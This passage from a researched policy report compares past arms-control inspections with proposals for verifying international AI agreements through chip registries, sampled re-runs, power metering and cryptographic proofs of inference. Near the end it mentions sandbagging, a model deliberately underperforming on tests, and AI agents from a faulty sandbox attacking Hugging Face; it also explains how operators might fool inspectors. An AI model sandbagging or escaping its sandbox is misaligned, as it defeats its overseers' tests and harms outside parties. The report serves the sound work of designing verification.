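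The IAEA also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began. Inspectors had planned to visit on 13 June (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

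Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and said the IAEA must keep its findings confidential (Liechtenstein, 2026, in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, since an inspector's report could help an enemy choose targets. But the IAEA says Iran cannot suspend its legal obligations. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where all the uranium is.

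### "Yellow rain" in Southeast Asia

In September 1981, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with fungal toxins for use as weapons. *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) describes the evidence. Refugees, many of them Hmong who had fought alongside the CIA in Laos, said that aircraft had sprayed an oily yellow liquid on their villages, causing vomiting, blisters and bleeding. They reported 260 chemical attacks in Laos and at least 6,500 deaths by the end of 1981. Laboratories found the toxins in samples of yellow-spotted leaves.

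Each kind of evidence had a weakness. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps run by former officers of the Hmong army. The walk to Thailand took two weeks, so the worst-injured victims never reached the doctors there. Refugees and resistance fighters carried many of the samples across the border, so those samples had no reliable chain of custody.

Scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen. The grains were hollow, as pollen is after bees digest it, according to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine. Ashton, Meselson and colleagues concluded that yellow rain was probably honeybee faeces. Some Hmong who looked at leaves spotted with bee faeces identified the spots as the chemical weapon.

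Fungal toxins can also occur naturally, so investigators needed to know how common they were in places nobody had attacked. Tests found none in 16 control samples, but also none in 57 samples from alleged attack sites. Sixteen control samples were far too few, because even if 17% of ordinary vegetation had contained the toxins, there would have been about a 5% chance of missing them in all 16. Many of the control samples also came from the wrong season.

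The UN voted 78 to 17 to send a group of experts, but they could not enter the areas of the alleged attacks. In 1982 they reported that the allegations were unproven, though they could not dismiss all the circumstantial evidence.

The toxin claim now looks very weak, but bee droppings explain only the spots, not every illness or death. Many Hmong survivors reject the bee explanation, and the United States had not withdrawn its accusation when Tucker wrote. A neutral team could probably have settled much of the dispute by taking samples from one affected village and its unaffected neighbours within days of a reported attack.

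### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have been evidence that the Soviet Union was breaking the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons.

The treaty had no inspectors. A country could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had also worked on yellow rain, heard Soviet doctors present the meat explanation in 1988 and found it plausible. He later discussed both cases in the Future of Life Institute interview *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain*.

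Meselson and a team of American and Russian researchers reached the city in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue and notes from 42 autopsies. The tissue showed damage around the lungs, typical of people who breathed in spores rather than ate them.

The team then used gravestones, an official list of the dead and interviews with families to work out where the victims had been in early April. These locations could help distinguish the two explanations, because bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold or eaten, whereas escaped spores would have made people ill downwind.

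Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow band that ran about four kilometres south from the laboratory. Sheep and cattle had died along the same line in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Several victims were reservists who had been in the band only while attending a course that began that day, which helped to establish the date.

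This is extremely strong evidence, because no one could have faked the match between the graves, the dead sheep and the wind. President Boris Yeltsin had also acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible. But investigators could not get in for 13 years, until after the Soviet government had fallen. They succeeded only because anthrax leaves lasting traces in tissue and two doctors had taken a serious risk to save samples.

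### Chemical attacks in Syria

UN inspectors were already in Damascus, investigating earlier allegations, when rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the suburb of Ghouta on 21 August 2013. They reached the first site five days later. Sarin breaks down quickly, but its breakdown products last for weeks in soil and blood.

The inspectors interviewed survivors and doctors, took blood and urine samples, and collected soil and rocket fragments. They sealed and documented each sample. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on these weapons, sends such samples to at least two approved laboratories in different countries and uses control samples to catch mistakes. The inspectors reported on 16 September that someone had used sarin on a relatively large scale.

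The inspectors did not say who had fired the rockets, because their mandate did not allow it. They published the directions some of the rockets had come from, and others drew lines on maps from the impact sites towards government bases. Critics replied that the rockets' range was too short for them to have come from those bases. The argument continued for years, partly because no official body had the job of settling it.

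In 2015, the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team that could name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team attributed several attacks to the Syrian government and two to the Islamic State. Investigators considered Khan Shaykhun, the site of a sarin attack in April 2017, too dangerous to visit, but samples from the victims' side and from the Syrian government both contained sarin. The sarin had unusual impurities that matched the ingredients in Syria's stockpile, which the OPCW had sampled when Syria gave it up. Because samples from opposing sides agreed, tampering was a much less likely explanation.

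In late 2017, Russia, an ally of Syria, vetoed the team's renewal. The OPCW's members bypassed the veto the following June by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In 2023, its new team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine cylinders on Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

The Douma case also damaged confidence in the OPCW. Leaked papers showed that one of its engineers thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand. The later team commissioned outside experts and rejected that view. But the OPCW would have been in a stronger position if it had published the disagreement and its answer before critics could present the leak as evidence of a cover-up.

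### Iraq before the 2003 invasion

UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq during the 1990s, in what Tucker (1996) called a "noncooperative environment", and left in 1998. When they returned in November 2002, American and British leaders were already saying that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones.

In less than four months, the UN team for chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. The inspectors found missiles that could fly further than the 150 km allowed, and supervised the destruction of about 70. They found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

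The IAEA examined American officials' claim that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for enriching uranium. Its experts studied the tubes, drawings and purchase records and concluded that the tubes were probably for artillery rockets. The IAEA also checked documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. It exposed them as forgeries within weeks of receiving them, mostly by comparing them with public information and genuine documents. One bore the name of a minister who had left office years earlier.

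The inspectors still could not prove that Iraq had no banned weapons. Iraq said it had destroyed old stocks of anthrax and nerve agent in 1991, but it lacked the records to confirm the amounts. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, reported these gaps and asked for more months of inspections. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began two days later. A large American-led search later found no stockpiles.

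Officials gave too little weight to inspections in Iraq that found nothing. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and that if it does, one intelligence tip in ten leads to the right building. If the weapons exist, inspectors have about a 4% chance of finding nothing at 30 suggested sites (0.9^30). By Bayes' rule, 30 empty sites should therefore reduce the 90% to about 28%. Many officials instead took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. That might have been true, but no inspection result could have changed the minds of officials who reasoned this way.

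### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15 and finally 10. These inspections ended in 2001, but the ban remained in force.

In 2014, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, then from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km. The treaty allowed the first kind of test for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, so either test could look legal to anyone who didn't know that both used the same missile.

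The United States didn't publish the tracking data, probably to protect its sources. Russia insisted that the 9M729 missile could fly only 480 km, and accused the United States of putting launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. In January 2019, Russia showed journalists and foreign officers what it said was the missile's launch canister. American officials stayed away, arguing that a static display could not prove how far the missile could fly.

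Russia's display of its 9M729 missile could not establish the missile's range, but an examination of the fuel tank and engine could have given a good estimate. Outside experts had suggested that Russia allow one in exchange for inspecting the American launchers in Romania, but the two governments never arranged this. NATO's members backed the American accusation that the missile violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

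Better physical evidence came from the war in Ukraine. In October 2025, after the treaty had ended, Ukraine's foreign minister confirmed that Russia had used the 9M729 against Ukraine. Another senior Ukrainian official, who was not named, said that Russia had fired it 23 times since August, and a Ukrainian military source said that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Photographs of debris showed parts marked with the missile's number. Ukraine is not neutral, but others can check wreckage and a known impact point more easily than secret tracking data.

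### What decided the outcomes

| Case | When outsiders reached the site | Best physical evidence | Who could block the inquiry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow rain | Not during the dispute | Spotted leaves, with poor custody | Laos and its allies | Toxin claim unproven |
| Sverdlovsk | After 13 years | Tissue, graves, weather records | Soviet Union | Solved |
| Ghouta | After 5 days | Blood, soil, rocket parts | Syria | Sarin confirmed, no official culprit |
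| Khan Shaykhun | Investigators did not visit | Matching impurities | Russia, by veto | Syria named before the veto |
| Iraq | Within weeks of the UN's demand | Tubes, missiles, empty sites | Iraq; the invasion ended the work | Inspectors largely right |
| 9M729 missile | Never | Debris, six years too late | Either party | Treaty collapsed |

Early access helped, but it was not always necessary. Investigators could explain the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak 13 years later because enough evidence had survived, and samples from opposing sides made up for the lack of a site visit to Khan Shaykhun. A method that both sides had accepted in advance was probably as valuable as early access. The OPCW already had approved laboratories and rules for handling samples, whereas the United States and Russia had no agreed way to measure the 9M729's range.

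A permanent organisation can prepare in this way, but countries disagree about how much it should decide. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* notes that the United States can judge compliance using its own powerful intelligence services, while many countries must rely on the international body. The Security Council has a role in dealing with violators (Roberts, 2001), but any permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally, so even a clear finding may change little.

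Investigators of AI incidents face some of the same problems as arms inspectors but lack most of the institutions that inspectors rely on. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders began work within weeks, but only with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. AI has no approved laboratories like the OPCW's. Such laboratories would have known beforehand how to copy, seal and divide the records.

### Does nuclear inspection suit AI?

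In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that the comparison with nuclear controls works well for the largest AI models. Training them takes large, visible data centres that only five to ten companies can afford. Each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain depend on only one to three companies. Belfield proposes an international agency to check national regulators, and a rule that countries could import advanced chips only if they met the agency's standards.

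The number of chips is less of an obstacle than it seems. If inspectors had a complete list and could test 300 chips at random, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation when 1% of the chips were in violation, whether there were 100,000 chips or ten million. Recognizing a violation is harder, because a chip looks the same whichever model it runs, while a New START inspector could see an extra warhead even under a cover.

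Civilian use makes AI harder to inspect. Most nuclear activity is civilian too, but inspectors can measure the difference between fuel and potential bomb material. The reactor running at Bushehr in Iran uses uranium enriched to 4.5%, far below the 60% in the missing stockpile. No similar measurement separates harmless computing from dangerous computing, and the same model can help both students and hackers.

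The IAEA's bookkeeping relies on the closing stock falling when someone steals uranium. It can't detect the theft of a trained model by copying, because the original is still there. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive.

Better algorithms can also reduce the computing needed for a given ability, whereas physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs. If the computing requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years, well below the threshold in the American state laws. Belfield accepts that algorithmic advances, or training spread over many sites, would weaken his proposals considerably.

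Software leaves logs instead of contaminated soil or spores in a victim's lungs, and those logs can be nearly as distinctive. The server address that linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face attack served much the same purpose as the impurities in Syrian sarin. But people can delete logs far more easily than they can remove sarin's breakdown products from a field, so AI investigators may have even less time than weapons inspectors to collect evidence.

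Biological weapons may therefore be a better comparison for AI models than missiles are, because they too are small, easy to reproduce and closely related to legitimate work. The precedent is discouraging, since the biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors. Years of negotiations over a system of visits and declarations failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching countries that cheated.

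### Which AI agreements could states check?

Rules about conduct are the hardest to verify with the methods used for nuclear arms control. In November 2026, Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post story summarised in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). Inspectors could count the missiles covered by such a commitment, but the software that advises a commander would be on some of the world's most secret computers, and a state could change that software after the inspectors left.

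Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged several kinds of agreement separately. They assumed that training could move to many small data centres, that algorithms would improve quickly, and that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work. Their ratings were:

| Agreement | Could states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
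|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Verification at data centres depends on equipment that states have yet to build and install. Harack and colleagues think it is achievable because chips are physical objects, so inspectors can attach controls to them, which they can't do with data or algorithms. They also point out that new ways of checking missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible. If so, states shouldn't wait for an agreement before developing this equipment.

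Krawec assesses how feasible 24 of the IAEA's tools would be for AI, without taking a side on whether to create an "IAEA for AI". Citing Michael Horowitz, she notes that sceptics often dismiss the idea because of differences in the technology, enforcement and the role of states. Her ratings vary by tool. She rates a shared database of public information about AI as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and gives voluntary reporting by companies a medium rating. She rates a full inventory of the hardware in each data centre low, because no international body has the power to demand one.

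These ratings are almost the reverse of the tools' importance in nuclear inspections. IAEA inspectors check the inventory, and the agency uses public information mainly to support its other evidence. Researchers could start on the database now, but it would be a poor substitute for the inventory, because a country that wanted to hide a data centre would be unlikely to publish its details.

Krawec's low rating is due more to the missing institution than to any technical barrier. Chips can carry serial numbers, as missiles carried identifiers under New START, and Belfield suggests a registry with random audits. Moscow had resisted on-site inspection for decades, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to far more intrusive checks because both governments wanted a treaty. Washington and Beijing have no comparable agreement on AI yet.

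## Data-centre inspections and technical proof of what chips have run

No treaty limits how much computing countries may use to train AI, so nobody has inspected a data centre to check compliance with such a treaty. Evidence on how these inspections could work comes from design studies and laboratory prototypes.

An agreement might prohibit countries from training a model with more than 10^26 operations without first notifying the others. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its full speed would take about 70 million hours to perform that many operations. A site with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so a secret run of that size would use only about 8% of them. To rule one out, inspectors would have to establish that the site used those hours for something else.

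In their July 2025 study, Baker and colleagues divide this job into four claims that inspectors would need to confirm:

1. The country really ran the computing jobs it declared.
2. Those jobs obey the rule.
3. The declared chips did no other large jobs.
4. The country has no large collection of undeclared chips.

A country that wants to cheat will choose the claim that is easiest to fake, so the reliability of the verification scheme depends on its weakest check.

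### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the main methods into six "layers". They think each layer, once fully developed, could provide evidence on all four claims on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Some features exist, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needs new hardware and new methods of analysis |
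| Power meters and other sensors | Readings show whether chips did more than their owner declared | Needs sensors, secure computers and better models of chip behaviour |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations to inspectors | Could start fairly soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff about the declared work | Could start fairly soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Agencies already do this kind of work |

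If three layers each missed 30% of violations for unrelated reasons, fewer than 3% of violations would get past all three. But the reasons may be related, since a state that can silence its engineers can probably also get them to tamper with a power meter. Baker and colleagues reply that tampering means more people know the secret, and any of them might talk.

### Counting the chips

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start with methods that need no new technology. Each government would declare its data centres and list its AI chips in a registry. Inspectors would visit, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and leave cameras and seals, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart rate a registry as highly feasible and think states could set one up in under a year.

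New chips are fairly easy to track because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. But data centres already contain millions of AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of them. The first inventory would therefore depend on what owners declared and on what intelligence agencies could find out.

Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by sending it coded messages and timing its answers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of it. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could have a different computer answer in the chip's place. H100s already contain such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a powerful state and thought a secure version was at least two years away.

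They also discuss fitting a small secure processor next to each existing chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tries to open it. They estimate that developing the processor would take one to two years, and making and installing it would take another.

### Re-running a sample of the work

To check what the chips had done, inspectors would need more than a complete inventory. Operators would have to declare each job and keep its code, data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. Inspectors could then pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them, and see whether the result nearly matched the later checkpoint. If the operator said its chips had been answering customers' questions, inspectors could re-run a random sample of the questions.

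Neither side would trust the other's computers for this. Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster" that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the machines, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building and may surround the machines with a metal screen to block radio signals. The cluster takes in the operator's code and model weights and outputs little more than "pass" or "fail". In a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues similarly propose a jointly verified data centre, along with purpose-built monitoring hardware in each country's own data centres. States have yet to build either.

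Inspectors would need to repeat surprisingly little of the work. If a fraction *f* of the declared work breaks the rule or never happened, and they check *n* pieces at random, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

As with random tests of the chips themselves, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection when *f* is 1%. If a forbidden run took up 8% of a site's year and was declared as something else, fewer than 40 checks would give the same chance.

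The formula assumes that the operator can't predict or influence which pieces inspectors will choose. The operator should therefore hand over hashes of all its checkpoints before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't prepare convincing records for only the chosen pieces.

It also assumes that every check gives the right answer. If a check detects only half of the violations it is applied to, the 95% falls to 78%. If honest work fails one check in 1,000, there is also a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.

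A true claim about what chips have run can fail verification because chips may produce slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order. Developers can largely prevent this with software that keeps the order the same. DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines both use such software in training, and Thinking Machines reports that it reduces speed by about 5%.

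Sampling also works only if the sampled pieces contain signs of the violation. An operator could join the records of two different training runs and present them as one. Every piece would then pass except the one at the join. If the record has 10,000 pieces, 300 random checks have only a 3% chance of finding that one. Inspectors would do better to run a test that takes little compute on every piece, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's weights.

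Operators could also invent work they never did, for example by writing "training" code that only copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order for the training data, which would make it much harder to construct a fake history backwards from a finished model. Inspectors could also test whether each checkpoint has memorised its most recent training data better than earlier data. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning, a method developers now use heavily.

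### Accounting for undeclared hours

An operator that leaves a secret run out of its declarations will pass every re-run, because inspectors can sample only the declared work, for which *f* is zero. Inspectors therefore need a separate measurement of how much computation the chips did.

A power meter can show that a chip is busy, but it is much harder to tell how many useful operations the chip is performing. Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at anything from below 1% to around 90% of full speed, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the code. Suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site says that its declared jobs ran at 30% of full speed and took all year, when they really ran at 40%. The jobs would have taken only nine months, leaving three months for a secret run of about 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the limit.

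Inspectors could instead assume that every job ran about as efficiently as it could have, and ask the operator to explain any hours left over. An honest operator with slow code would then be suspected. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help, which would also lower their electricity bills. Inspectors could also compare the rise and fall of a chip's power use with the pattern expected from the declared job, though they don't yet know how easily an operator could imitate that pattern.

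Because these measurements are imprecise, Baker and colleagues think they suit rules under which a small undeclared share of computing does little harm, so the choice of limit matters a great deal. At 10^26 operations, the secret run takes 8% of the site's computing for the year, which could easily fall within the margin of error. At 10^27, it would take 79%, and an operator would struggle to explain so many missing hours.

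Network taps could give more detail, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A tap on the links between individual chips would capture the most, but these links are proprietary and extremely fast. Depending on where inspectors placed it, a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in a tenth of a second to ten seconds, so it would have to keep only samples. Taps between servers would be easier to install but would miss much of the traffic. Baker and colleagues also say that confirming from the samples that a cluster ran only what its owner declared is an unsolved problem.

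Scher and Thiergart prefer the simpler approach of making large training runs impractical instead of trying to recognise them. Inspectors would let chips communicate freely within groups of, say, 128, but severely limit the data going in and out of each group. Questions and answers in text would still fit through the connection, but the huge updates that chips exchange during training would not. A group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 operations on its own. Inspectors would not have to see any code, and Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would be enough. The method would be less effective if developers learned to train models with much less communication between groups.

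### Asking the people who ran the chips

Large training runs still involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees privately see parts of what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly in person. An engineer who had worked on a job missing from the declaration could then tell the inspectors without having to leak a document.

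A secret is more likely to get out when more people know it. If each person has an independent 2% chance of revealing it in a year, the chance that at least one does so is 64% with 50 people but only 10% with five. A government could restrict a secret run to a few carefully chosen engineers and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to interview. They advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

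### Records signed by the chips

Chips could also produce the evidence themselves. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved basic software, and that software could sign a certificate listing the code, data and model used for each job. Baker and colleagues think this method could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any verification layer, because it records the computation directly.

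Some chips already on sale have a related feature, confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted from outsiders while the chip works on it. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. It lets a tester examine a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the tests.

Such features are much less effective against a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

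*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current versions are generally unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Users also have to trust the company that designed the chip and manages its keys. China might reasonably refuse to rely on Nvidia's word in a treaty with the United States.

### How a cryptographic proof works

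A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust the chip. It lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. For a language model, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company converts its model's weights into a compact code, called a commitment, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, and the company can't feasibly find different weights that would produce the same one.
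2. A user sends a prompt, and the company runs the model and returns the answer.
3. The company expresses the calculation as a vast set of equations linking the committed weights, the prompt and the answer. It then produces a proof that it knows weights that satisfy all of them.
4. The user's computer tests the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. If the company used another model, the test will almost certainly fail.

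Checking a calculation can be much faster than repeating it. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. A checker can choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and see whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion to calculate *C* by the standard method. If any number in *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for language models use more complex random tests and disguise the numbers so that the checker learns nothing about the weights.

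### FlashProve

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a working prototype that the company built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

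| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead per chip, compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

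This is a big advance. As recently as that February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), citing work from 2024, reported that the best such methods were thousands of times slower than running a model normally. The comparison is rough because the models and hardware differ.

Proving every answer would still take far too much computing, but a company could prove a sample. At 72 times the normal computing per answer, proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the company's total. The company could sign every answer when it sent it, and an auditor could later choose 300 at random for the company to prove. If the company had secretly substituted a cheaper model for 1% of the answers, the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching it.

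Users have to trust that the software matches the mathematics. The researchers used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to confirm that the method is sound. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic warns that the technical paper, the Lean version and the working code may not fully agree, so someone still has to compare them by hand. In *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, Constantin (2026) quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

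Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, but they would be only a small part of the evidence for the training rule. FlashProve can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, but not how many operations were used to train it or what the company's other chips were doing. Researchers at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to the amount of computing used in training, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. Even if they succeed, a country could prove the figure for every model it admits to having while hiding another one.

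### Other prototypes

Several groups have built systems that are faster or need less computation, usually by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the company reveals only randomly chosen parts of a model's calculation. This cut the time to produce a proof from minutes to milliseconds in tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. A company that altered only a tiny part of the calculation would be more likely to escape notice.

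*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records compact fingerprints of the values a model computes internally. These can reveal that a provider has changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision. The checker has to run the same model to compare fingerprints, so the method suits openly available models better than secret ones.

The start-up Attestable reported in August 2026 that it could prove 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B on one H100. *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, by noze, points out that Attestable had released nothing by 12 August that would let outsiders repeat the test, and had not said which proof system it used. Anthropic's results are easier to check because it published FlashProve's code.

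Work on monitoring whole data centres is at an earlier stage. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg presented a prototype for re-running a model's answers that copes with small differences between chips. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described initial measurements of chips' power use, which they hope will distinguish broad types of work without revealing secrets. Mauricio Baker outlined how inspectors could avoid replacing hardware by testing what chips hold in memory. For example, an inspector could fill most of a chip's memory with random data and demand it back quickly. If the chip returned all the data, it would have had little room for a hidden model.

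### How soon inspections could begin

The three main design studies agree that simple inspections could come well before reliable technical monitoring. None gives a total cost.

| | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available early | Registries, chip counts and cameras | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Satellites and intelligence, which show only the broad picture |
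| Time for technical monitoring | At least two years for secure chips; two to three for add-on processors | No date; depends on research | A few years of serious effort |
| Main expense | Securing and tracking the chip supply | Possibly millions of sensors or replacement chips | Monitoring hardware and a shared data centre |

The studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people worked on more than one of them. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Harack studies, and Aaron Scher worked on the Harack study as well as his own.

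The estimates also depend on efforts that governments have not made. Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that secure on-chip methods were at least two years off. Two years later, they are still not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's overview from December, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen. Inspectors can easily confirm that a site is drawing almost no power, but shutting it down also stops all its harmless work, and delays in developing better tools would prolong that loss.

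### Protecting secrets and finding scattered chips

Inspectors might steal the secrets they are given access to check. The trusted cluster is the main safeguard. A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information, so 300 such answers could reveal at most 300 bits, while a model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains eight trillion bits. Human auditors who design new tests as they go would need more information than pass-or-fail answers provide. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could eventually do this work, because the two sides could wipe the AIs' memories afterwards.

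Monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, open designs and take apart a random sample of the devices. This would protect the inspected country, but a cheat would have time to study the public design for weaknesses.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem. About 5,000 H100s, roughly what the money in the Texas smuggling case would buy, could perform 10^26 operations in only 19 months. An owner could also spread hidden chips across many ordinary buildings and link them over the internet, so Harack and colleagues would extend monitoring to small data centres. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory, because a smuggled chip is missing from the registry wherever it is installed.

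A higher limit would make small hidden clusters less useful, since the same 5,000 chips would need 16 years to reach 10^27 operations. But algorithms keep improving, and Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit is likely to work indefinitely. They see verification as a way to monitor the most capable models while countries prepare defences against what those models can do.

### Rules about what models do

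A limit on training doesn't restrict how people use the finished model, and a developer can make a model much more dangerous with a little extra training. To enforce rules on use, inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few highly secure data centres and monitoring them closely. This can't work for a model that anyone can download, and it would fail if someone stole the weights.

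Countries could also agree to test one another's models for dangerous abilities. Confidential computing could help show that the tested model is the one in use, but the reliability of the result would still depend on the quality of the test. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly, among the unsolved problems.

The training rule would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI could have notified every government about its new model, passed every inspection of its chips, and still run the same hacking test with the same faulty sandbox. A system like FlashProve might have helped Hugging Face identify the model sooner, but only if OpenAI had attached proofs to its agents' commands.
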